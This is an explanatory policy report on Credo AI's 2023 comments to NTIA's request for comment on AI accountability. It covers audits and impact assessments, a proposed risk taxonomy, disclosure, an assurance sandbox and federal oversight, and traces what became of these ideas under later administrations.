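# Credo AI's comments to NTIA's 2023 request for comment on AI accountability

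## The 2023 consultation and the company that answered it

Credo AI is a California company that sells governance software, which organisations use to record their AI systems, risks and compliance with rules. In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked the public for advice on AI accountability. AI accountability means holding those who build or use AI systems answerable for harms and false claims, with consequences when they fail. Credo AI sent written comments that year, and NTIA drew on them for a policy report in March 2024. One of the ideas it quoted from Credo AI was an "assurance sandbox", a trial scheme in which companies would test voluntary guidelines with limited legal exposure.

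### What NTIA asked

NTIA advises the President on telecommunications and information policy. Most of its programmes concern broadband access and the radio spectrum (NTIA, 2023). It has no power to write binding rules for AI companies. The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2023), a research centre that favoured market-based accountability, pointed out in its own comment that anything NTIA published would have only persuasive value. Commenters were therefore trying to shape advice that other parts of government could take up or ignore, rather than the text of a draft regulation.

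NTIA published the request on 13 April 2023 in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal, with comments due by 12 June. It asked 34 questions under six headings: the objectives of accountability, existing models for it, whom it should cover, the information it needs, the barriers to it, and the policies government might adopt. Respondents did not have to answer every question.

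Some of NTIA's questions were almost philosophical, such as whether any goals of trustworthy AI cannot be turned into standards. Others were more practical. NTIA asked what audits cost and who should pay for them, who should calculate a system's risk, whether rules should be set sector by sector or for the whole economy, and whether liability waivers would make credible audits easier to carry out. It also asked whether accountability practices could have "meaningful impact in the absence of legal standards and enforceable risk thresholds". That last question matters most for a company like Credo AI, because much of the accountability work in 2023 was voluntary.

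The federal government already had two voluntary documents to build on. The White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, and in January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another Commerce Department agency, issued an AI Risk Management Framework, a process that organisations can follow to find and handle risks. NTIA borrowed NIST's description of trustworthy AI, under which a system should work dependably, avoid endangering people, withstand attacks and faults, protect privacy, limit harmful bias, and be open enough that people can understand its outputs and hold someone responsible for them. A system can do well on some of these criteria and badly on others.

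Four days after the deadline, NTIA reported roughly 1,447 comments. NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024) later gave a total of more than 1,440 unique comments, about 1,250 from people writing for themselves and about 175 from organisations or people writing in an institutional role. Industry, including trade associations, submitted about 48% of the institutional comments, or about 84, including Credo AI's. Advocacy groups submitted about 37%, and universities and other research bodies about 15%. According to NTIA, one of its employees read every comment.

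### Assurance, assessment, audit and certification

In the Federal Register, NTIA noted that official and academic documents use "assessment" and "audit" in various ways, without a standard definition, and asked commenters to propose better definitions. To see how the terms differ, suppose a software firm builds a tool that ranks job applicants, and an employer uses it to decide whom to interview. The firm is the developer and the employer is the deployer.

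An *impact assessment* is a structured review, usually done by the developer or deployer, of whom the system could affect and how. Before switching the tool on, the employer might ask which applicants it could shut out, what data it learned from, and how a rejected applicant could challenge the result. The assessment produces a reasoned account of possible harms, which can be useful even without measurements.

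An *audit* tests the system against stated criteria. One criterion for hiring tools is the four-fifths rule from US employment law, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate as a sign of discrimination. If a tool recommends 30 of every 100 men and 21 of every 100 women, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, and the tool fails this criterion. New York City already had a law requiring bias audits of certain automated hiring tools when NTIA sent out its questions.

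The use of "audit" has varied most over who does the testing. NTIA's 2023 request allowed for internal audits, even ones by the team that built the technology, but its *Glossary of Terms* (2024) limited the word to independent evaluations. A third-party audit, in the strict sense, comes from a body independent of both the developer and the deployer. Under that definition, an employer that runs the four-fifths calculation on its own tool has evaluated the tool but not audited it, even though an independent auditor would do the same arithmetic.

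A *certification* is a formal statement by some body that the system has met a standard. The applicant-ranking tool might carry a certificate, based on an audit, that buyers could look for. People also speak of certifying auditors, which means formally stating that they are competent to do the testing. NTIA defined neither certification nor impact assessment in its glossary.

*Assurance* covers all of these practices, along with the documents and disclosures that support them. It gives outsiders evidence that a system deserves trust. Accountability also requires consequences for the firm or the employer if, for example, the audit finds that the ranking tool disadvantages women.

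NTIA often compared AI assurance with financial auditing, which lets investors trust a company's accounts. But accountants work to generally accepted principles built up over decades, while most uses of AI had no equivalent in 2023, and NTIA itself expected practices to keep varying for some time. It also passed on a warning from researchers that an audit with too narrow a scope can create false confidence. The ranking tool, for example, could pass the four-fifths test and still be useless at picking good employees. After NTIA had published its definitions, the advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology complained in *Assessing AI* (2025) that people still often used "auditing", "impact assessment" and "assurance" interchangeably.

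### Credo AI in 2023

Navrina Singh founded Credo AI in March 2020 and runs it as chief executive. Company announcements name Eli Chen as co-founder. When NTIA's deadline passed, the firm was a little over three years old and had raised about $20 million. *Credo AI raises $5.5m to build ethical AI governance platform*, in AI Business, lists Decibel, AI Fund and Village Global as the investors in an early $5.5 million round. In May 2022 Credo AI (2022) announced a further $12.8 million, led by Sands Capital. Those two rounds total $18.3 million, but in July 2024 Credo AI put its total at $41.3 million after a new $21 million round, which implies about $20.3 million before it.

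The 2022 announcement named Mastercard and the defence contractor Northrop Grumman as leading customers, and listed finance, insurance, retail, defence and technology as the industries Credo AI served. The company planned to use the money for product development, sales and a stronger "tech policy function" to support emerging standards and regulations. Writing to an agency like NTIA was therefore part of its business, and it had a financial stake in rules that would lead more organisations to govern their AI formally. Singh was also one of 27 members of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the President.

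Singh (2022) gave the fullest early description of the product in *Prepared Testimony of Navrina Singh*, delivered to a House subcommittee in September 2022. The software supplies "Policy Packs" for a customer's particular use of AI. Each pack turns laws, standards, industry practice or the customer's own rules into technical and procedural requirements. Credo AI Lens, an open-source testing tool, then checks the customer's models and datasets against these requirements. Finally, the software generates documents such as assessment reports, transparency reports and model cards, which briefly describe what a model does and how well it does it.

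For the applicant-ranking tool, the hard part of this sequence is choosing the test. Singh distinguished two ways of measuring bias. Parity of outcomes means that a system confers a benefit on different groups at similar rates. Her example was a ranking system that should recommend Black women for hiring about as often as white men. Parity of performance means that a system is equally accurate for everyone. This suits a program that looks for tumours in scans, which should not find breast cancer equally often in men and women. She concluded that no single definition of fairness works for all AI systems, and her examples support this. Choosing the measures is also a service that a company can sell, and Credo AI's staff worked with customers to do it.

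Singh listed "audit reports" among the documents the platform could produce. Many of these would not count as audit reports under NTIA's later definition. When a customer uses Credo AI's software to evaluate its own model, the evaluation is not independent, because the customer still makes the judgement. The evaluation may still be good, and an independent auditor could work from the record of it.

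Credo AI has grown since then. It advertises that the research firm Forrester named it a leader in AI governance software in 2025 and that *Fast Company* ranked it sixth in applied AI in 2026. It has also added AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), to its platform. Agents were also the theme of its *The AI Trust Summit 2026*, held in New York in October in partnership with Microsoft.

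### The filing and the evidence for it

NTIA posted the comments on Regulations.gov in docket NTIA-2023-0005, and document NTIA-2023-0005-1452 is an index of the commenters. The account of Credo AI's filing rests on NTIA's quotations from it and on the company's own statements, which leaves its exact date, its signatory and its length unsettled. It has at least nine pages, because NTIA cited page 9. (NTIA had asked commenters to number their pages, so its references are precise.)

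NTIA quoted commenters mostly in footnotes, to support or illustrate its own points. In the *Increase federal government role* section of its 2024 report, a single footnote quotes the sandbox proposal from page 5 of Credo AI's filing, next to a similar idea from the Future of Privacy Forum. The quotation is good evidence of what Credo AI proposed, but it gives little idea of how much weight the company put on the proposal or what qualifications came with it.

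The company's own statements are more detailed but are less direct evidence of what its filing said. In *Written Statement of Navrina Singh*, Singh (2023) told a Senate forum in November 2023 that the United States needed assurance sandboxes, a common taxonomy of AI risks, wider use of impact assessments and a dedicated federal overseer. She wrote this more than five months after NTIA's deadline, and a month after President Biden's executive order on AI had changed the policy setting. Her statement can therefore explain ideas that NTIA quoted from the filing, but it cannot establish what else the filing contained.

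### The report of March 2024

NTIA published its conclusions on 27 March 2024 in the *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, with Ellen P. Goodman as principal author (Goodman, 2024). The report's central idea is a chain that runs from information to evaluation to consequences. Documentation, disclosures and outsiders' access to the system provide the information that makes evaluation possible. Evaluation includes audits and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. It then feeds into consequences from liability law, regulation or the market.

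For the applicant-ranking tool, the developer would hand over data on past recommendations, an auditor would calculate the selection rates, and a regulator, a court or a disappointed customer would act on the result. If any link is missing, the others lose most of their effect. Goodman argued that disclosure in particular does not make a company accountable unless somebody can use what it discloses. The report deals mainly with the first two links, which NTIA called accountability inputs, and concentrates on developers and deployers. It has much less on how courts and regulators should use those inputs, and it largely leaves copyright to other agencies.

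From this chain Goodman derived eight recommendations in three groups.

| Group | Recommendation | What government would do |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Audits and auditors | Work with outside parties on guidelines for AI audits and the people who perform them |
| Guidance | Disclosure and access | Improve standard disclosures about models, training data, performance and limitations |
| Guidance | Liability | Recommend how existing liability rules apply to AI, and supplement them where needed |
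| Support | People and tools | Invest in datasets, computing power, skilled staff and access for evaluators |
| Support | Research | Fund work on testing methods and on tools that trace where AI content comes from |
| Regulatory requirements | Independent evaluations | Require evaluations and inspections of high-risk models and systems, as needed |
| Regulatory requirements | Cross-sectoral capacity | Build central expertise, possibly with registries of high-risk uses, incidents and audits |
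| Regulatory requirements | Contracting | Make suppliers, contractors and grantees adopt sound AI governance and assurance practices |

The sixth recommendation goes furthest, and NTIA worded it in two ways. NTIA (2024) wrote in a fact sheet issued the same day that federal agencies should require independent audits and inspections of high-risk AI. In the full report, it wrote that agencies should do so "as needed", under existing or new powers, and envisaged mandatory evaluation only "in some circumstances". The full report is the better guide to what NTIA was recommending, since it left each agency to decide when a requirement was justified, and some agencies would have needed new authority from Congress first. NTIA could not order any of this itself, and within ten months a new administration was responsible for the decisions.

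## Risk taxonomy, impact assessments and common standards

On page 3 of its filing, Credo AI recommended a "taxonomy of AI risk," an agreed classification of the kinds of harm AI can do. The taxonomy would show developers and deployers which areas matter most when they assess a system's potential impact. Goodman also cited pages 4-5 of the filing for the idea that government should develop a taxonomy or hierarchy of risks, which companies could use to set priorities.

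A taxonomy sorts harms into kinds, and a hierarchy also ranks them. NTIA's report contains an unranked list of harms that commenters raised, including inaccurate outputs, discrimination, environmental damage and lost jobs. An employer planning to use a tool that ranks applicants could use such a list to see that discrimination, privacy and access for disabled applicants deserve close attention, and that fake news hardly matters. Without a list, the employer's engineers might check only for problems they already know how to test.

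Two years earlier, Credo AI (2021) had argued to NIST that nobody could judge whether AI rules were working without first knowing which systems were risky. It also thought companies neglected some sources of risk, such as who was on the development team and where the data came from.

The filing's position on impact assessments is harder to establish. In the passage that NTIA quoted, the developer or deployer assesses its own system. The passage does not specify when the assessment should happen, whether everyone should use the same template, or whether the law should require it. Singh's Senate statement came after the filing, so it cannot settle what the filing said on these points. A year after NTIA's deadline, Gamboa (2024), in *Credo AI's Comments on NIST’s Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards*, was still asking for clearer definitions of "risk assessment" and "AI impact assessment",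 so Credo AI evidently did not think the field had settled what an impact assessment was.

### The argument for shared categories

NTIA quoted the taxonomy proposal without Credo AI's reasons for it. The natural argument is that if each company sorts risks in its own way, nobody can compare their assessments, so buyers and regulators cannot rely on them. On this argument, government should help set the categories.

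Goodman made a similar argument when she wrote that under-developed standards leave companies unsure how to comply, make audits less useful, and give customers, government and the public less assurance. Her footnote refers generally to page 6 of Credo AI's filing. The wording is hers, so page 6 probably discussed the problems caused by weak standards but may not have listed the same ones.

A hypothetical example shows how far shared risk categories would help. Firm A and Firm B each sell a tool that ranks job applicants, and each has assessed its own. Firm A sorts its risks under fairness, security and legal compliance. Under fairness, it reports that its tool recommends women at 90% of the rate for men, well above the four-fifths rule's 80% threshold. Firm B uses the headings accuracy, data protection and candidate experience. Under accuracy, it reports that its tool recommends 82% of qualified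 men and 80% of qualified women.

Although both results look good, an employer choosing between the tools cannot tell which one treats women better, because Firm A measured parity of outcomes and Firm B measured parity of performance. Neither firm mentions disabled applicants.

Now suppose both firms adopt a taxonomy with the categories discrimination, privacy, security and accessibility, and agree to report both measures of discrimination.

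| Invented test results | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Men recommended | 300 of 1,000 | 360 of 1,000 |
| Women recommended | 270 of 1,000 | 252 of 1,000 |
| Women's rate as a share of men's | 90% | 70% |
| Qualified men recommended | 240 of 300 (80%) | 328 of 400 (82%) |
| Qualified women recommended | 180 of 300 (60%) | 200 of 250 (80%) |
| Tests of access for disabled applicants | None | None |

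The employer now learns that Firm A's tool overlooks 40% of qualified women, that Firm B's tool fails the four-fifths rule, and that neither firm has tested accessibility. The first two findings come from the agreement on measures. Only the third comes from the taxonomy itself, because each firm had to admit the gap under its new heading.

Even with the same measures, the comparison is unreliable. Firm A's test had equal numbers of qualified men and women, while Firm B's had 400 qualified men and only 250 qualified women. A tool that recommended exactly the qualified applicants in Firm B's test would have scored 62.5% on the four-fifths test, worse than the 70% Firm B's tool scored. The firms may also have meant different things by "qualified". One might have used recruiters' ratings and the other later job performance. A reliable comparison would require running both tools on the same applicants.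 NIST has done something similar for face recognition since 2002, testing private developers' algorithms and finding that accuracy varied with race and gender.

Firms need shared categories before anyone can compare their assessments, but they also need shared measures and, for the strongest comparisons, shared test data. A taxonomy, which supplies the categories, is the easiest of the three to produce and achieves the least by itself.

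### BSA's case for required assessments

BSA, a trade group for business software companies such as Microsoft, IBM, Salesforce and Workday, also favoured impact assessments, but cared much less about comparing them. BSA's 2023 *Comments on the National Information and Telecommunications Administration AI Accountability Policy* contain a more detailed plan than anything NTIA quoted from Credo AI. Under this plan, federal law would require both developers and deployers to assess high-risk uses before launch, every year afterwards, and whenever the system's intended purpose or type of input data changed materially.

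The duties would differ by role. The developer of a hiring tool would record the tool's known limitations, the data behind it and how the developer evaluated it before sale. The employer would record why it was using the tool, what it told applicants and how it monitored the results. The assessments would stay confidential, although regulators could ask for them in an investigation, and companies could self-certify that they had completed them.

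BSA thought assessments were valuable mainly for the changes they prompt inside a company, and feared that companies would search less thoroughly if they had to publish their findings. It also quoted a report by its member Workday and the consultancy Access Partnership, which praised impact assessments as practical because they "do not rely on technical standards". Assessments for internal use do seem to work without common standards. A firm can discover that its tool rejects disabled applicants without knowing how any competitor defines accessibility. A regulator investigating one company can likewise check its assessment against the law without comparing it to another company's.

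Some people can rely on an assessment without comparing it to others. Comparison matters most to a buyer choosing among several tools, or to an agency with hundreds of systems and only enough staff to inspect a few. BSA's plan would give that buyer little more than each seller's assurance that it had completed an assessment.

The plan would also need at least one shared classification, to define which uses are high-risk. If each company decided for itself, a company could avoid the duty by classing its hiring tool as low-risk. Goodman thought draft White House guidance for federal agencies was a promising model. It treated certain categories of system as affecting people's rights or safety by default, but allowed exemptions in particular contexts.

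BSA gave an example of the problems mismatched categories can cause. New York City's rules for auditing hiring tools require employers to calculate selection rates for groups that differ from those used by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law. An employer subject to both may have to do the calculation twice and explain two sets of results.

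Other commenters wanted much more than BSA did. The research institute Data & Society argued in *Response to the NTIA's Request for Comment on AI Accountability Policy* (Oduro, Singh and Metcalf, 2023) that the law should require public-facing documentation as well as impact assessments. The Center for American Progress (2023), a think tank that NTIA cited alongside Credo AI on the need for a taxonomy, considered voluntary measures insufficient. Global Partners Digital warned that without measurable standards, an impact assessment could appear to provide accountability while providing little.

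Firms have reason to be lenient when they assess their own products, so their assessments can be comparable and still all be too favourable. This is an argument for independent audits, whatever categories the firms use. Princeton CITP (2023), a university centre for technology policy, asked NTIA for several overlapping mechanisms rather than one.

### Who should set the categories

Even if buyers need common categories, government may not be the right body to write them, partly because standards contain value judgments. Goodman quoted the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) as saying that a standard for bias audits may have to state how much variation by race or gender a system can show and still count as unbiased. In the invented example, a standard based only on the four-fifths rule would pass Firm A and fail Firm B, while one that allowed a gap of at most five percentage points in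 the share of qualified applicants recommended would do the reverse.

Leaving the choice to the firms still requires a judgment, however, and lets each firm pick the measure on which it looks best, as both did at first. CDT's point is a better argument for making these choices openly than for having no standards. CDT does not seem to have opposed common categories, since CDT (2024) later urged NIST to prioritise "comprehensive taxonomies of harms and mitigations", along with more research into how people use generative AI.

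Listing harms requires fewer judgments than setting a minimum standard for each. Firms can agree that accessibility belongs on the list while disagreeing about how accessible a tool must be. Ranking the harms is more contentious, because someone has to decide whether, say, a leak of applicants' data is worse than a wrongful rejection. Credo AI's idea of telling companies which areas are "most important" would require some such ranking.

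Private standards bodies could do the work instead, but Goodman found that their AI standards were immature and avoided questions of value, and that industry dominated the process. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) usually takes about three years to turn a proposal into a published standard. Buying the standards that commenters cited would have cost more than $1,700, an obstacle for a small charity that wants to take part. Researchers could also maintain a taxonomy. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2023) proposed one that the research and policy communities would develop and regularly update.

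Government has the advantage of being able to publish its categories for free and connect them to existing law. But it still faces the problem that uses of AI differ. Goodman contrasted automated vehicles with test scoring, and a template detailed enough for one would be largely useless for the other.

European data protection law deals with a similar problem by setting the topics an assessment must cover and leaving the details to each company. According to BSA's summary, a company must describe what it will do with personal data and why, assess whether this is necessary and proportionate and what risks it poses to people's rights, and say how it will address those risks. A bank and a hospital can both follow this outline, and a reader can check whether either has skipped a topic, but cannot compare the size of the risks they report.

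Templates for AI already existed too. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, pointed NIST to three, from the Canadian government, the US government's Chief Information Officers Council and the European Union. Goodman suggested a modular approach, with a common base for all sectors and extra modules for particular uses. A hiring module could contain both measures of discrimination from the example. An employer could then compare hiring tools with each other, though not with a system that scores loan applicants.

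### NTIA's response and later standards

NTIA noted the call for a taxonomy but did not make it one of its eight recommendations. Goodman pointed instead to NIST's ongoing work on "profiles", which give more detailed guidance on applying its AI Risk Management Framework in a particular field. Her example was a profile for inclusive hiring, which the Department of Labor's disability employment office was preparing with partners. It was meant to help employers consider disability and accessibility, which both invented firms missed, when they use AI to recruit.

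A profile can list what a firm should examine, but the framework is voluntary, so a firm can ignore both. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, told NTIA that this gave companies too little incentive. Even willing users had trouble. Gamboa reported in June 2024 that some government agencies struggled to understand when and how to adopt the framework or its profile for generative AI.

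NIST's generative AI profile, completed in July 2024, lists 12 risks, including false outputs, harmful bias and breaches of privacy. It is the closest federal counterpart to the taxonomy Credo AI wanted, although it covers only one type of AI. When government sets the risk categories, a new administration can change which harms companies are told to look for. A year after the profile, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its main framework.

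Impact assessments now have an international standard, ISO/IEC 42005, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in May 2025. It was still a draft when NTIA issued its report, and Goodman complained that outsiders could not read the draft without ISO/IEC membership or access through a national standards body. The standard offers guidance on how and when to assess an AI system's effects on people and society, and on how to document the results. Because it is guidance, two sellers of hiring tools can both follow it and still choose different measures of bias.

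## Disclosure, the assurance sandbox and federal oversight

Credo AI suggested disclosing some information about AI models to the appropriate regulator and to "downstream application developers", the firms that build products on someone else's model, but "not the general public" (page 8 of its filing, quoted by Goodman). According to Goodman's summary, Credo AI also proposed, on page 9, special disclosures to government about foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. These disclosures would cover the models and the companies' processes, including safety and governance.

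### Who would see the disclosures

Suppose the applicant-ranking tool runs on another company's large language model. That company knows the most about the model's training data and weaknesses. Credo AI's proposal would give this information to the firm building the tool, which needs it to decide whether the model is suitable for hiring, and to regulators, who need it to enforce the law. The employer buying the finished tool would depend on that firm to pass the information on, and applicants would not receive it. Singh later asked the Senate for disclosures throughout the "entire AI value chain", which would presumably include the employer.

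Goodman did not quote Credo AI's reasons for leaving out the public, but other commenters gave reasons to be cautious about disclosure. The law firm DLA Piper warned that a more transparent model is easier for bad actors to manipulate. The International Center for Law & Economics thought transparency duties could expose trade secrets. Researchers at Berkeley complained that long technical documents did not serve users or the people a system affects, which supports giving the public a shorter document rather than none.

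The Campaign for AI Safety, an advocacy group, took the opposite view from Credo AI and wanted the law to require AI labs to publish their training datasets, model characteristics and test results. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), a business lobby, suggested disclosing much less, on a card that an average person could understand, listing the type of data used, the AI's purpose and the company's own safeguards. Consumer Reports argued that accountability tools were not enough unless individuals also had due process rights. Applicants would struggle to use such rights without information. The Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that victims of discrimination may not know that an AI system played a part in the decision.

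NTIA also had evidence of what developers publish when nobody sets a standard. Meta listed the sources of LLaMA's training data by percentage, but for LLaMA 2 it mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's size, its training method or the computing power used to train it. The BigScience project described the specific data sources for its BLOOMZ model. Goodman concluded that readers could not easily tell whether a developer was hiding information or did not have it. A regulator reading confidential documents would have the same difficulty unless someone specified what the documents had to contain.

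### When a developer finds a serious flaw

Credo AI's choice of who should receive disclosures works well for some flaws and badly for others. Suppose the model's developer discovers that invisible text in a CV can make the model rank that applicant first. Publishing this immediately would teach applicants the trick. If the developer tells only the firm and the regulator, the firm can start removing hidden text before many applicants use it.

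Suppose the developer discovers that the model marks down CVs with a gap for medical treatment. Keeping this secret would mainly protect the companies, since an attacker would gain little from knowing it. Some applicants have already missed out on jobs because of it and may have a legal claim, but they would not find out unless the regulator, the firm or the employer decided to tell them.

Warning users privately is also harder when anyone can download a model. A developer that releases its model this way may not know who has built on it, as it would if it sold access, so the surest way to warn them all is to publish the warning.

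A better approach, used in software security, is to tell the people who can fix a flaw before telling everyone else. Several commenters urged NTIA to borrow from that field by adopting "responsible disclosure", rewards for people who find flaws, and a standard naming scheme for AI flaws like the one for software vulnerabilities. Goodman called these "sound ideas" and particularly liked the rewards. With staged disclosure, the public would learn about the hidden-text trick after it was fixed, but could learn about the medical gaps much sooner.

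Goodman accepted part of Credo AI's position, citing page 8 of the filing when she said that some disclosures might be confidential, such as information given to government about large training runs. But NTIA recommended that information go to whichever audiences needed it, sometimes including the public, through documents such as model cards or labels like those on food. Federal agencies would support NIST's work on a standard baseline for these documents. This did not require legislation, although Goodman thought a law could speed it up.

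Goodman also wanted deployers to share information with developers. An employer might notice before the model's developer that its tool was rejecting people with medical gaps in their work history. NTIA proposed a national database of incidents to collect such reports, along with a registry of high-risk systems. Goodman recognised that a registry could help attackers find weaknesses, so some entries would need to be confidential even under her more public approach.

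### The assurance sandbox

A regulatory sandbox usually lets a company test a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, even if the product might break existing rules. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that promotes model laws to state legislators, told NTIA that Arizona and Utah already had successful sandboxes. In Credo AI's "assurance sandbox", companies would also test the rules. They would try out voluntary guidelines on transparency and reducing harm, and help revise them as they learned what worked. Companies would have "limited indemnity to start" and would face only non-financial consequences for breaking the guidelines. Credo AI described the scheme as essentially a "'safe harbor' for sincere mitigation efforts".

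A draft guideline might tell sellers of hiring tools to correct any large gap in selection rates within 30 days. A seller in the sandbox might find that retraining its model takes 60 days, but that people can review the tool's rejections in the meantime. The guideline could then be revised to change the deadline and add the human review. The chance to make such revisions is a good reason to have a sandbox, and was especially so in 2023, when few people had experience applying AI rules. Without some protection, though, the seller might not want to record the gap, in case a rejected applicant used the record in court.

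It is much less clear what protection Credo AI had in mind. "Indemnity" normally means that someone else agrees to cover a company's losses, while a "safe harbour" protects the company from liability if it meets certain conditions. An applicant whom the tool unlawfully rejected could still seek damages from an indemnified company, but a safe harbour might block the claim.

| What the protection might cover | What the rejected applicant could still do |
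|---|---|
| Breaches of the voluntary guidelines only | Sue under discrimination law exactly as before |
| Fines from regulators as well | Sue for compensation, although the seller would pay no fine |
| Private claims, through an indemnity | Sue for compensation, which the indemnity's provider would pay |
| Private claims, through a safe harbour | Claim nothing from a seller that met the conditions |

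Protection limited to the guidelines would be worth little to companies, because breaking a voluntary guideline does not normally lead to a fine. Removing private claims would be worth far more, but applicants harmed by the experiment could not sue, even though they had not agreed to take part. NTIA could not have done this, since Congress would have to change the law that gives applicants their claims.

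The word "sincere" creates another difficulty. If the company judges its own sincerity, the condition is meaningless. If a regulator or a court judges it, the company cannot be sure in advance that it will be protected, so it may stay out of the sandbox. A better test would be whether the company tested the tool before selling it, reported the problem by a fixed deadline, warned its customers and followed the agreed plan for fixing it.

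The European Union took a similar approach in its AI Act, which became law in 2024. Under Article 57, a company in an AI sandbox remains liable for damage to other people, but regulators will not fine it for breaking the Act if it keeps to its agreed plan and follows their guidance in good faith. Regulators must still judge what counts as good faith, but they can check the company's conduct against the plan. Credo AI's proposal would be much easier to defend if it also kept companies liable for damage and protected them only under these conditions.

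NTIA quoted the proposal alongside sandbox ideas from at least seven other organisations. Safe harbours for AI companies were more controversial. Senator Dick Durbin urged NTIA to resist attempts to exempt developers and users of AI from liability, and the advocacy group Global Partners Digital thought liability waivers were inappropriate. Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC rejected any system that relied on voluntary compliance.

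The AI Policy and Governance Working Group made the narrower suggestion that safe harbours should protect companies and researchers from undue liability or retaliation when they take part in good-faith audits. This would encourage people to look for faults without excusing the harm those faults caused.

Goodman wrote that safe harbours and sandboxes should be "thoroughly examined", with advice from affected people as well as from the companies that would benefit. None of NTIA's eight recommendations included the sandbox Credo AI had proposed. The closest was the recommendation on liability, which called for a meeting of legal experts and affected communities. Goodman noted there that independent evaluation might require protection for researchers and liability for auditors.

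### A new agency or stronger existing ones

Reading confidential disclosures and running a sandbox both require a competent public body. On page 5 of its filing, Credo AI asked the government to establish "dedicated oversight of the procurement, development, and use of AI" and to consider creating a new independent agency or Cabinet-level position with authority to oversee AI systems.

Congress has traditionally given the heads of independent agencies some protection from dismissal, so that they can make decisions the President dislikes. A Cabinet-level official has no such protection but is better placed to coordinate departments. Either could help with problems that involve more than one regulator. For example, a lender's tool and an employer's tool might both run on the model that marks down medical gaps. A banking regulator would hear about the loans and the Equal Employment Opportunity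 Commission about the jobs, and they might not realise that both problems had the same cause.

The idea had support in industry and politics. Microsoft endorsed a new regulator to license foundation models, and the Center for American Progress saw value in a distinct government body. According to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed an agency that could conduct audits and license companies developing AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. In *Options for an AI Governance Entity* (2023), the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, listed expertise and institutional memory among the advantages of a standalone agency. It thought any new authority should help decide which uses of AI were highly consequential and review individual tools.

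The Center for Growth and Opportunity objected that existing accountability mechanisms would apply to AI, and wanted NTIA to identify lasting market failures before government acted. It also noted how broadly NTIA had defined AI. Such a broad definition is a serious problem for a new agency, because its territory could overlap with almost every existing regulator's. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, preferred to equip those regulators to deal with AI. Google DeepMind suggested a compromise in which existing regulators would oversee AI in their own sectors, with guidance from a central body such as NIST.

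A new agency would also need powers beyond reading disclosures, such as the power to take a faulty model off the market, or it would achieve much less. AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* argues that any effective regulator must be able to challenge some of the biggest companies in the world. It suggests drawing on the powers of the Food and Drug Administration, which can recall products and bar offenders, and on the power to make binding rules. Goodman's quotation from Credo AI mentions "oversight authority" but none of these powers.

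Like Credo AI, NTIA thought government needed more capacity to handle risks that cross sectors, but it left open whether to put that capacity in existing agencies or new ones and did not commit to a Cabinet post. The jobs Goodman listed included keeping the registries, coordinating audit standards, and reviewing and certifying some high-risk systems before release. She also thought sector regulators would probably need more capacity and perhaps more legal authority.

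NTIA was more definite about procurement. It wanted to make sound AI governance a condition of federal contracts and grants that involve AI. Goodman expected the government's purchasing power to influence the wider market, which is plausible because a firm that has to document its hiring tool for a federal customer can give much the same documents to a private one. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group went further, proposing that agencies hire an independent evaluator for an AI system at the same time as they buy it.

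### What became of the federal programme

When NTIA published its report, Roll Call expected the recommendations to inform decisions by Congress and the executive branch in the following months. But much of the programme depended on President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

The order had required developers of certain highly capable models to report to the federal government, a requirement very close to the disclosures on page 9 of Credo AI's filing. The White House announced in January 2024 that it had begun to compel such reports. In September the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made them quarterly, but Trump revoked the order before the department finished the rule, and compulsory confidential disclosure stopped. NIST's AI Safety Institute, which tested models, continued under a new name,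 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The rules for the government's own AI lasted better. On 28 March 2024, the day after NTIA's report came out, the White House budget office told agencies to assess and test AI systems that could affect people's rights or safety. That autumn it issued rules for buying AI. The Trump administration replaced both documents in April 2025 but kept much of their structure. Agencies still had to list their uses of AI and to test, assess and monitor "high-impact" systems, though the new rules dropped some specific duties about discrimination.

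In December 2025 the budget office also told agencies to obtain documents such as model cards from companies selling them large language models. This carries out part of NTIA's contracting recommendation, but it does not necessarily make the information public. Its main purpose was to enforce Trump's requirement that the models be truthful and ideologically neutral. The purchasing rules also do not cover grantees, whom NTIA had wanted to include.

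Other parts of the programme never began. When the administration changed, the government had not created an AI agency, a Cabinet-level AI post, an assurance sandbox, or NTIA's national registries of high-risk private systems and audits. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended sandboxes, but mainly to help companies and researchers deploy and test AI quickly. Participants would share their data and results, which Credo AI might have welcomed, but the plan did not present the sandboxes as a way to develop guidelines on transparency and harm.

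States have required some of the public disclosure that Credo AI did not ask for. According to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, California, New York and Illinois now require developers to publish their safety frameworks and explain what they do about catastrophic risks. A federal executive order of December 2025 began an effort to limit state AI laws. In its *Statement on the White House Executive Order* (2025), Credo AI advised businesses to keep investing in governance programmes that could work across jurisdictions.

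By 2026 the Trump administration had become more interested in oversight. In May, Data & Society complained in *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight* (2026) that early reports of the White House's plans mentioned neither audits nor impact assessments. The proposed working group would reportedly include only government and industry, and exclude independent researchers, labour representatives and the communities AI affects. Claims Journal (2026) reported in July that the administration was considering a watchdog modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates US brokerage firms under Securities and Exchange Commission supervision.

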